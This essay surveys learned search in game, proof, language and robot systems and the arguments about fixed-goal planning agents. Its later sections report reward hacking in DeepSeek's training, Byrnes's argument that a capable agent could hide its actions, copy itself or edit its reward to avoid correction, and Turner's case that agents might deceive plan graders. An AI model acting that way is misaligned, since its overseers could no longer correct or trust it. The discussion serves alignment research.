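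Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out more of the mechanism in a similar network. Its internal numbers form 96 grids, called channels. In many of them, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will later move from that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

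The network extends its plans using small sets of weights that it applies at every square. Suppose a box has to go two squares right and then down to a target. The network marks a push to the right beside the box, and one set of weights extends the mark to the next square in that direction. Another set can turn the path downward. At the same time, the network extends a second path backward from the target until the two paths meet. If a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number in the channel that holds the path's marks, and the same weights carry that number back along the path, erasing the last few steps. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

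These weights contain part of a world model, since they encode how each push changes a box's position. The same weights also extend the plan, whereas MuZero's search uses a separate model. Like Leela, the network has a value output as well as an action output, but the agent takes the action the network produces without using the value to compare moves. Within the network, the choice between paths depends on the strength of their activations.

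The planning method works on boards much larger than the 10×10 boards used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

### What realists and reductionists can claim

Goal realists think that a trained system's goal is a distinct thing inside it. An optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense needs both a search and an explicit objective, and the Sokoban network gives goal realists evidence for the search. It learned something very close to one, and its training included no search that it could have copied. Leela is weaker evidence on this point, but its network did learn to look ahead even though it normally plays inside a hand-written search program. Hubinger and colleagues thought that such a program would leave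 a network less to gain from learning to look ahead.

Finding the objective is harder. In the Sokoban network, the closest thing to one may be the weights that start a path at each target square. The experiments fit two descriptions of these weights. A realist could say they represent the goal. A reductionist could reply that they respond to a feature of the board, as other weights respond to walls, and that "getting boxes onto targets" is our description of what all the weights achieve together.

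Leela's value output, which estimates the chance of winning, is a better candidate. It was nearly always right about the overridden puzzles, so a realist can say that the network knew which move was best and made a mistake in choosing. The full engine's behavior supports this reading, because the engine corrects the move when it searches further. But the network alone cannot search further, and nothing in it requires the policy to agree with the value.

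The policy gives the reductionist a stronger argument. In these puzzles, look-ahead supports a sacrifice, but a habit of safe play outweighs it. This fits Belrose and Pope's picture of many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, fairly well if look-ahead counts as one of them. Their picture also fits Cruz's finding that the network relies on different heads for different types of puzzle. But a realist can reply that a preference for safety need not conflict with the goal of winning. Safe play helps win most games, and even a player with only one goal would need rules of thumb when there was no time to calculate.

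These results do count against one version of realism, in which a learned search controls the network and determines its output, like the outermost loop of a wrapper-mind. Leela's look-ahead is only one of several influences on its move, and a pawn on an irrelevant square can be enough to make it pass up a checkmate. The networks studied so far are small and play a single game, so a larger network with more varied training might be organized differently.

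Steering Leela's network against safe play changes how it tries to win but leaves the goal of winning in place. A more direct test would be to try to change only the goal, as programmers can in a hand-written chess search by reversing the sign of the result. If researchers could find a small change that made the network use its look-ahead to lose as skillfully as it now wins, realists would have something close to the "goal slot" that Carlsmith described.

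## Uses of learned search outside board games

A board game gives a search program four things at no cost:

- exact rules, so the program can work out the position after any move
- a short list of moves, about 35 in a typical chess position
- a clear result when the game is over
- unlimited cheap practice, because the program can play itself millions of times without leaving the computer

Few problems outside games come with all four, so search there usually needs substitutes. MuZero replaced the rules with a learned model, which supported long searches better in Go than in Atari games. The table covers five later systems. AlphaProof proves theorems, DeepSeek-R1 is a language model whose developers tried tree search and gave it up, V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm, and two Dreamer agents play Minecraft.

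| System | Exact rules | Short move list | Clear result | Unlimited cheap practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Had them: a proof checker runs every step | Replaced it: a network suggests a few steps | Had it: the checker accepts or rejects the proof | Had cheap attempts, but needed a supply of problems |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Had them: each new word just extends the text | Lacked it | Had it for mathematics and code | Had cheap attempts, but needed questions with checkable answers |
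| V-JEPA 2-AC | Replaced them: a learned model | Replaced it: random samples of movements | Replaced it: similarity to a goal photograph | Lacked it: under 62 hours of robot video |
| DreamerV3 | Replaced them: a learned model | Replaced it: a policy network picks the action | Had it: the game shows what the player has collected | Had it, though the game runs slowly |
| Dreamer 4 | Replaced them: a learned model | Replaced it: a policy network picks the action | Had it: the game shows what the player has collected | Replaced it: practice inside the model |

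### Proof search with an exact checker

AlphaProof is the closest of these to AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it searches for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A position is the set of facts available so far and the goals still to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new position, so it supplies the rules and the result.

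A network with three billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. Tactics are pieces of text, and there are too many possible ones to list, so the search uses six suggestions at a time and samples more along important lines.

Each tactic subtracts one point, which rewards the program for finishing sooner. Samuel had to add a similar incentive to his checkers program. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that must all be proved. The position is then worth as much as its worst subgoal, much as the opponent's best reply sets a position's value in minimax. If one of two subgoals takes three more tactics and the other takes seven, the position is worth min(−3, −7) = −7, whereas adding the two values would give −10.

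Practice was harder to arrange in mathematics because it has no single starting position from which self-play can reach the others, as chess does. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts, so even a bad translation was usable for practice. The limit for each problem started at 250 simulations and rose by 17% after every failure, up to 16,000. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days.

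As in AlphaZero, training reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with only 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions could not reach with far more. When a long search still failed, AlphaProof could generate variants of the problem and train on those before trying again. Hubert and colleagues report these success rates on past Olympiad problems:

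| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Searching 360 times as long raised the success rate in combinatorics by only 2.3 percentage points. Exact rules and a clear result are not enough for search to succeed if the network rarely proposes the right step.

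At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after days of computing. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the combined score matched a silver medalist's.

### Tree search over text

Ordinary writing has no equivalent of Lean to check it, and the number of possible continuations is enormous. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into both problems when it tried to improve a language model by AlphaZero's method. The developers divided answers into steps, used MCTS with a learned value model to search for good solutions, and planned to train on the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, places this attempt early in the model's development.

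*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons why tree search didn't produce the repeated cycle of improvement that made AlphaZero strong. The first is that the search space is much larger than in chess. Ten plies of chess at 35 moves each give about 3 × 10^15 lines, while ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10^50. The developers limited the number of continuations at each step, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second reason is that it is hard to train a value model to judge half-finished arguments. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors spoil the answers that the next round of training would use. DeepSeek found that search with a value model could still improve the answers of a finished model.

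DeepSeek's successful method uses neither a search tree nor a value network. The model writes 16 complete answers to a question, and a program checks each one. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of 16. If four answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The other answers in the group thus provide the comparison that a value network would otherwise provide.

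With this method, the first version of the model raised its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches within a single answer. The Sokoban networks had also learned from reward alone to revise their plans, but DeepSeek started with a model that had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning.

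DeepSeek's developers avoided using neural networks to reward answers in mathematics and code because of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in ways its makers did not intend. They did use them to judge qualities like helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer use could lead to hacking. Berliner's chess programs had the same problem with their evaluation functions, but in DeepSeek's case the exploitation happens during training, so the fault can become part of the model.

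DeepSeek's failure with tree search doesn't rule it out for language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) added tree search to training on questions with checkable answers, where progress often stalls, and found that in many cases it helped more than training for longer.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) suggests that a strong language model can do without much of this machinery, at least when it has an exact checker. The paper compares several agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the simplest, the model writes part of a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The most elaborate agent can also call AlphaProof, and it keeps a collection of partial proofs that another language model ranks. It chooses which one to work on next using a formula related to AlphaZero's selection rule.

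The elaborate agent solved nine of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, at a few hundred dollars each. The simple agent later solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained systems toward simple loops of this kind. But they chose the nine problems because the elaborate agent had already solved them, so the comparison doesn't measure how the simple agent would have done on all 353.

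The failures show why the checker matters. Many of the highest-ranked partial proofs moved the whole difficulty into one unproved statement that restated the problem, and telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Other proofs relied on theorems that the model had made up. The ranking, a kind of evaluation function, favored proofs that were no closer to success, but they could not pass Lean's check for a complete proof.

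Lean can check a proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the question a mathematician had in mind. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent found proofs that depended on one reading of the word "density". The researchers corrected the statements, and the agent solved those versions too.

For most leading commercial language-model agents, the developers haven't disclosed enough about training or operation to establish whether the agents use explicit search with a separate value function. DeepSeek's published method doesn't, and neither does the simple Gemini agent. The elaborate agent can call AlphaProof, which uses both. The published results show that strong reasoning doesn't require a program like AlphaZero's, but they don't rule out that some agents use one.

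### Planning and practice in learned world models

A robot arm has no checker and no written rules for what happens when it pushes a cup. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network at Meta on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict an encoding of what was missing. Because it doesn't have to predict the picture itself, it can ignore details such as the position of every blade of grass. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video to predict how the encoding changes when a robot arm moves. This training used no rewards and no record of which attempts had succeeded.

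To set a task, people supply a photograph of the desired outcome. The program encodes it as z_g and looks for movements a₁ to a_T that minimize

E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

Here z encodes the current camera image, s is the arm's position, and P is the model's prediction of the encoding after T movements. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two encodings. If the prediction were (2, 5) and the goal (3, 3), E would be 1 + 2 = 3.

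The search draws 800 random movements, keeps those with the lowest E, and draws the next 800 near them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image, and the program plans again. In a timed comparison, the program looked only one movement ahead (T = 1). Each movement was at most about 13 centimeters and took 16 seconds to plan. Replanning makes up for errors in the model. In one test, the right movement was 0.1 units to one side, but E was lowest at about 0.05, so the chosen movement would bring the arm only about halfway there.

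Assran and colleagues tested the program on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
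| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

They also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It needed four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task.

People did the long-range planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. For pick-and-place, they supplied three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten, and the third for four. Without the intermediate photographs, it would have to plan much further ahead, and as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The researchers also tried several camera positions before they found one that worked.

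Even so, a new photograph gives V-JEPA 2-AC a new goal without retraining. MuZero can't change goals this way, because the rewards of one game shape its model. V-JEPA 2-AC is therefore closer to Carlsmith's idea of a goal slot, though only for goals that a photograph can express and for plans this short.

Dreamer agents train a policy on imagined play inside a world model, rather than using the model to plan each move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on DreamerV3, tested this approach on collecting diamonds in Minecraft. Every game takes place in a new random world, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. All the DreamerV3 agents found at least one within 100 million steps of play, without human examples, though not necessarily in every game. Several strong earlier methods got as far as making an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

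Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 learned its model of the game mainly by reconstructing what it observed, and much less from reward. A model that depends less on one reward should be easier to reuse for another. Anand and colleagues' experiments with MuZero partly support this, since reconstruction helped on new levels but hardly at all on new robot tasks.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game, Minecraft, during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes its two-billion-parameter world model, which learned from recorded play and takes in 192 frames at a time. A policy that practiced inside this model was the first to obtain diamonds from recordings alone. It did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data, and it beat policies that only imitated the recordings. However, practice inside a model can also teach a policy to exploit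 the model's mistakes, which go uncorrected without real play.

### LeCun's design for a general agent

V-JEPA 2 grew out of a much larger plan that LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The paper is the closest published blueprint for a general agent that searches a learned world model to pursue a partly fixed objective.

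LeCun's slides from April 2022 show six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module computes the agent's "discomfort", and the actor searches for actions that minimize it. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

The cost has a fixed part and a learned part. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the fixed part, the intrinsic cost, as "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)". It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent. The learned part, the critic, predicts the intrinsic cost of what will happen later. The total cost of a state s is

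C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s),

where the IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms come from the trainable critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v.

Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor or take a longer route. Within the planning horizon, the shortcut has an intrinsic cost of 1 and the long route has an intrinsic cost of 3. The critic predicts a further cost of 4 for the shortcut, because the robot is likely to fall, and 0.5 for the long route. The robot takes the long route because its total cost is 3.5, compared with 5 for the shortcut. If the critic had learned to predict only 1 for the shortcut, the robot would cross the wet floor, even though the intrinsic costs would be the same. The critic has the same role as AlphaZero's value function, and its errors can likewise lead to a worse choice of action.

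LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent could not drift into bad behavior. It might include a drive to stand and walk, curiosity, a liking for human company, and discomfort at human pain. The drives would be fixed, but the configurator could change their weights between tasks. Whether such an agent has the single fixed goal of a wrapper-mind depends on whether the weights count as part of the goal.

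Writing these drives is much harder than defining checkmate. Programmers can write a test for checkmate because they also wrote the program's representation of the board. LeCun's agent would learn its own representation of the world, so nobody would know in advance which numbers in it stood for a person in pain.

The robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC covers only part of the design. It has perception, a world model and a search for actions, but the objective it minimizes is the distance to a photograph that people choose. It has no fixed drives, critic or configurator. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, still presents it as the planning result of this line of research, and nobody seems to have published a working version of the whole design.

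### Where the reward would come from

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. An agent acting in the world at large would lack all four things that a board game supplies, and the clear result may be the hardest of them to replace.

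Silver and Sutton point out that the world is full of measurable signals, such as costs, exam results, heart rates and energy use. They think a single signal might be enough to produce broad abilities, but people could not direct an agent trained that way. They propose a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would optimize this reward, while an outer process retrained the network to please the user, based partly on how satisfied the user was.

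Byrnes replied in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future systems will probably have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models, but argues that nobody knows what reward function would make them safe. He had made a similar objection to LeCun's paper.

Part of Byrnes's objection is that an agent could score well without doing what the user wanted. It could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. User feedback could catch the paint shaker. Byrnes accepts that turning an agent off, fixing its reward and retraining it works today and will keep working for a while. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

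The other part applies Byrnes's point about AlphaZero, that a planning agent mostly relies on learned values. The reward would correct those values only after the agent had acted, which would be too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function. Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to such a drug, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their reward to match their values.

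Byrnes doesn't find the good behavior of language models very reassuring here. These models learn to imitate human writing and so pick up human habits, including kindness. An agent that learned mainly from reward would observe how people behave without wanting to do the same. His later essay *Foom & Doom 2* adds that programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language, which makes it harder for them to say what they mean.

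Silver and Sutton could answer that their reward network might take ordinary language as input. But the network would then be a learned judge, and DeepSeek avoided learned judges for its reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them during training. That experience supports Byrnes's concern about flawed rewards, but it doesn't test his prediction that capable agents would resist correction, which rests on an argument about planning. Byrnes has worked on the problem for years and says he has no good plan for solving it either.

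## Arguments from game programs to general fixed-goal agents

Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton about what reward a general planning agent should have, but both sides assume that somebody could build such an agent. Game programs suggest a way to do it, through an argument with three premises:

1. Programs can learn a world model, an evaluation function and a policy.
2. A search that people write can bind these parts to an objective that people fix.
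3. Nothing in the binding depends on the domain, so the same search would work for any subject the parts had learned.

If all three are true, people could assemble a general wrapper-mind by training the parts on the world at large and putting the search around them.

No single game program supports the whole argument. MuZero learned a model, a value function and a policy, but in board games its search doesn't use a written objective. AlphaZero's search does, but it relies on written rules instead of a learned model. The robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC comes closer, since it uses a learned model to search for movements that lead toward a goal people supply. But it plans over very short distances and has neither a learned value function nor a policy.

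### Three proposals for building the agent

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, gave a detailed recipe in reply to a commenter who didn't know how to build an agent with a separate utility function. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is.) Cannell's example is an agent that maximizes diamond tools in Minecraft:

1. Train the world model of a MuZero-like agent until it matches the game's own simulation.
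2. Find the numbers in the model that represent diamond tools, and write a simple function that counts the tools.
3. Train the full agent with this count in place of the usual score.

The finished agent has a learned model, a planner that may use learned estimates to save time, and a utility function that people wrote. Cannell concludes that, within the game, the learned parts can't corrupt the goal. In the real world, the model would be imperfect and computing power would limit the planning, but he argues that the resulting errors needn't push the agent toward a different goal. To move the agent to a new domain, people would repeat the three steps.

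MuZero's usual training would suit the first step poorly. Its model learns only what helps predict reward, value and policy, so if the score didn't depend on diamond tools, the model might not represent them. DreamerV3 is closer to what Cannell needs, because it learned its model of Minecraft mainly by reconstructing its observations. It has also collected diamonds, but the game's own data showed when it had, so nobody had to identify which of the model's internal values represent diamonds.

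The commenter objected that a concept of diamonds taken from one system may fail once a more capable planner relies on it, because the planner will produce situations that the concept did not previously cover. Cannell replied that the concept is exact in Minecraft, where a diamond tool is a definite kind of object. This answers the objection for Minecraft, but the commenter was asking about the real world.

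lc's short loop, which asks an oracle for the best command and runs it, leaves open how to build the parts. Each command must produce the most paperclips in combination with the commands that the loop will run later, so the oracle has to do all the long-range planning. The example shows that binding a goal to a capable enough oracle takes almost no work, but building the oracle is as hard as building the agent.

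A reader of Ruthenis doubted that an agent that searched over all its outputs would be fast enough to compete in a complex environment, since running a learned habit takes much less computation. Ruthenis replied that an agent can do both. It can use planning to decide to make coffee and leave the muscle movements to learned skills, and the planner can treat any sufficiently reliable skill as a single action.

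This makes the search far smaller. Suppose making coffee takes 200 movements, with ten choices for each. A planner that chose every movement would face 10^200 sequences, while one that chose five skills from a list of 100 would face 100^5, or ten billion. OptionZero does something similar on a small scale when it plans with sequences of several actions. Ruthenis thinks people mostly work this way too, and that they can act roughly like wrapper-minds when they badly want something, such as their first million dollars.

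### Values inside the skills and the oracle

Pope's concern that lc's oracle would have goals of its own applies to learned skills too. His example in the discussion of nostalgebraist's second post was evolution, which selected humans for a single result, reproduction, but produced creatures that want many other things. Pope also thinks a learning system has no definite internal boundaries between agents. As its parts specialize, they form what he calls a "fuzzy haze" of possible subagents, whose values differ, conflict and change over time.

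One answer is that a system can learn to predict without acquiring a goal. The rules of chess favor neither player, and V-JEPA 2-AC's model learned from video without any rewards. If the oracle were only a model of this kind, it would have no goal for people to remove.

But a world model alone doesn't make search computationally feasible. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's search performs badly without the policy to guide it, and MuZero learned both its policy and its value function under a particular reward. Pope's doubt is therefore strong for the policy and value function, which narrow the search, though weak for the world model. A hand-coded search can overrule the policy and value function when it reaches an actual outcome, as AlphaZero's does at checkmate, but outside games few plans lead to such a clear outcome that the search can reach.

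### Reversing AlphaZero's reward

One way to test whether a program's parts are separable is to change its goal after training and see which parts still serve the old one. Suppose programmers reverse the scoring of finished games inside AlphaZero's search, so that a loss counts as +1 and a win as −1, and change nothing else. In an invented position, White has three moves, one of which gives checkmate at once. AlphaZero's neural network scores the other two.

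| White's move | Before the change | Results reversed | Results and network values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give checkmate | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Win a rook | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Give away the queen | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The original program gives checkmate, but the program with the results reversed wins the rook, because its network still values positions for a player who is trying to win. It would tend to build up winning positions and then avoid finishing the game, so many of its games would probably end in draws.

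Reversing the network's values as well makes the program give away its queen, which may be a mistake even for a player who wants to lose. The network's values are estimates for games in which both players try to win. AlphaZero's search always gives the opponent the opposite score, so after the change it models the opponent as trying to lose too. A queen may be worth keeping in such a game. In chess problems called selfmates, White forces an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and White usually needs strong pieces to do it.

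MuZero would be harder to redirect, because in board games its search has no written result to reverse.

| Part | AlphaZero after the change | MuZero after the change |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The written rules still work | The learned model may lack what the new goal requires |
| Result inside the search | Serves the new goal at once | None to change |
| Value function | Serves the old goal until retrained | Serves the old goal until retrained |
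| Policy | Serves the old goal until retrained | Serves the old goal until retrained |
| Search procedure | Still works | Still works |

Nobody seems to have published this test on AlphaZero, but some experiments have changed a planner's goal. In robot experiments by Anand and colleagues, MuZero did much worse on new tasks until it had trained on them. Those tasks required unfamiliar movements as well as new rewards, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of reward alone. V-JEPA 2-AC can switch goals without retraining, but it has no value function or policy that would need to be adapted.

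A more precise version of the test would measure how much retraining a program needs after its reward changes, compared with training from scratch. Retraining AlphaZero's network to lose would probably take less time than training a new one, since a player trying to lose also has to know which pieces attack which squares. The difference would indicate how much of the network's knowledge is about chess in general rather than about winning.

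### A goal with no component behind it

Some goals that people attribute to a program are not stored in a separate part that someone could reverse. In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a conversation with a chess programmer, who said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but this goal was not written anywhere in the program. Dennett used the example against Fodor, who held that minds store beliefs and desires in a kind of inner language.

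Shannon's formula, which gives a player a tenth of a pawn for each available move, shows how such a habit can arise. Suppose each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, and White is choosing between moving the queen to h5 and a knight to f3.

The queen move raises the number of squares the queen can reach from 4 to 13 and gives the king one extra move. It also takes three moves away from Black, two by pinning the f-pawn and one by blocking the h-pawn, so it scores 0.1 × (10 + 3) = 1.3 pawns. The knight move gets in the way of White's own queen and f-pawn, which leaves White with two fewer moves, so it scores −0.2. A program that looked one ply ahead would prefer the queen move, even though the formula has no term for bringing out the queen.

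A programmer couldn't delete this habit directly. Lowering the weight on available moves would weaken it, but would also change many other decisions. By contrast, a single test defines checkmate, and the programmer can reverse how the program scores the result. So the same program can have one goal that corresponds to a component and another that exists only as a pattern in its moves. Someone watching a general agent reliably pursue something couldn't tell from that alone which kind of goal it was.

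### The price of interchangeable parts

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge objects to the idea that an agent's goals can be easily swapped. Planning every action from scratch takes a lot of computation, so builders do much of it in advance by training policies and value functions. But a policy learned for one reward may do very badly under another.

*Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a summary of a related post, adds that search improves with depth, while amortization improves as the learned function becomes a better approximation.

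Training can make an agent even more specialized if it has no separate world model. The network then learns only what matters for its reward, and people can't recover the information it left out. Millidge sees fully interchangeable parts as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. He thinks the steepness of this trade-off at high levels of ability will influence whether the future contains one general AI system, several, or a very large number of specialized ones. He reports no experiment to support this argument, though MuZero's drop in performance on new robot tasks is consistent with it.

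The LessWrong version of *Orthogonality is expensive* adds a distinction between orthogonality in design and orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design is what the "orthogonality thesis" usually means, which is that an AI system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Millidge's argument is about orthogonality at runtime, an agent's ability to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. One reader replied that design was always the core of the thesis and that the distinction belonged in the main text, and Millidge moved it there.

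A wrapper-mind doesn't need orthogonality at runtime because it never switches goals. If builders choose the goal before training, specializing the agent for that goal makes it more efficient. DeepMind trained AlphaZero this way, with every learned part adapted to winning. Millidge's argument therefore counts against inserting a goal into a general planner afterward, as lc's loop does, but not against training all the parts for one goal from the start. With parts trained together, a badly chosen goal would be hard to change later. The builders might also end up with the shallow substitutes for the goal that Pope predicts.

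Millidge also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems). The theorem gives little reason to think a general wrapper-mind is impossible, because useful goals share much structure, while the average includes countless goals that nobody would choose, such as a particular position for every atom in the universe.

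Another reader of the LessWrong post suggested that foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, are flexible enough to pursue most, but not all, goals that a person might plausibly have. If that is right, lc's oracle might not need unlimited flexibility to be useful for many goals, though it would not work for all of them.

### Goals that nobody can write down

Millidge has a separate argument against the premise that the binding doesn't depend on the domain. He asks what input a hand-written utility function for a paperclip maximizer would take. If the input is the agent's observations, the designers would have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors. The agent would also get no credit for paperclips out of view, so it would have a reason to keep staring at the ones it had instead of looking away to make more. New or broken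 sensors could make the function useless.

The other possibility is to define the function over the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, which can include paperclips it can't see. But the agent's representations will change as it learns, and a fixed function written for the old ones won't change with them. To write a function that kept working, the designers would have to understand the internal representations of a future system more intelligent than themselves.

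Neither problem arises in chess, where fixed rules define the board and the winning positions. Outside chess, Millidge expects the utility function to be learned from examples. If so, the agent's experience can change it, and the agent would not be a wrapper-mind. Its goal might drift or generalize badly from the examples, but people might also be able to correct it with better data.

Builders could turn an agent with a learned utility function back into a wrapper-mind simply by freezing the function after training. The goal would then be fixed even though nobody had written it down. Freezing it would bring back the problem of changing representations, unless the builders also froze the representations or trained a translation between old and new ones. So Millidge's argument makes it unlikely that people can write an exact goal for a general agent, but it doesn't rule out a fixed goal.

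Millidge also expects a planner to find and exploit errors in a learned utility function. He thinks the agent would then behave incoherently, acting on noise, which would limit how effectively it could pursue a wrong goal. A reader objected that an agent can pursue any utility function coherently, including a broken one. For example, if the function had come to depend only on the agent's sensor readings, the agent would have a stable goal of controlling those readings.

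Cannell's hand-written count of diamond tools avoids errors in the utility function, but Millidge points out that a planner can also exploit errors in its world model. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 plans, and the best would really produce five diamond tools. Because of an error in the model, another plan appears to produce 50 but would produce none. The agent chooses that plan even though its count is exact, because it counts the tools in the imagined outcome.

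Cannell could reply that the agent is still trying to get diamond tools and will learn from its failure. This is a good reply in Minecraft, where failures do little harm and the agent can start again. It is less reassuring if a single mistaken plan could do permanent damage.

### Agents that optimize evaluations of plans

If people can't write a goal down, they might train a grader to predict how well each plan would achieve it, and have the agent search for the plan with the highest grade. Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, argues that such an agent values high grades instead of what its makers had in mind. If the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, for example, the agent has a reason to look for plans that mislead the grader into predicting too many. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent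 of comparable intelligence.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing things that she would judge to be hard work. Only the second child has a reason to deceive her, or at least to find behavior that she would mistake for hard work. In the story, the first child notices that talking with friends about a video game will distract him later in class, so he leaves the conversation.

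Turner doesn't object to planning itself. The hard-working child thinks of a few plans and chooses one that seems good, but his aim is to work hard, not to find the plan that scores highest by his own judgment. A reader of Turner's draft imagined the child learning some neuroscience and mistakenly asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that the child could make a mistake like this, but the child would not be looking for mistakes.

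The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that instilling a value directly can go wrong in much the same way. A child whose value was slightly off might care about doing challenging work, and so take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans isn't necessarily safe, because safety depends on how the agent came up with them. Turner thinks that directly instilled values can be imperfect without causing disaster, whereas a single bad plan that the grader overrates can ruin the outcome.

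Shah's reply shows that Turner has not given a reliable way to build the safer agent. Turner's criticism of the assembled agent still stands, because it concerns what such an agent would pursue, whether or not people could build one. An agent that searched for the highest grade from a frozen grader would still have one fixed goal, though not the one its makers wanted.

Errors in an agent's evaluation may be a bigger problem for general agents than board games suggest. Turner expects misleading inputs to cause little trouble when an agent has only a few possible actions, and a chess program has about 35 moves to choose from. Its search also scores finished games by the rules of chess, so no move can make those scores wrong. Even so, KataGo's defeats at Go show that a learned evaluation can fail badly when an opponent looks for its errors. A general agent that could propose any plan that fits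 in a few paragraphs of text would have far more chances to find such errors, even without an opponent.

### Whether AlphaZero could become a general agent

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that AlphaZero cannot become a general agent by improving itself. In their account, an agent can acquire beliefs by learning, but a new desire has to come from a desire the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A general agent needs what they call productive desires, which can direct its behavior in many contexts. AlphaZero has none, and they argue that it could not derive them from the desires it has.

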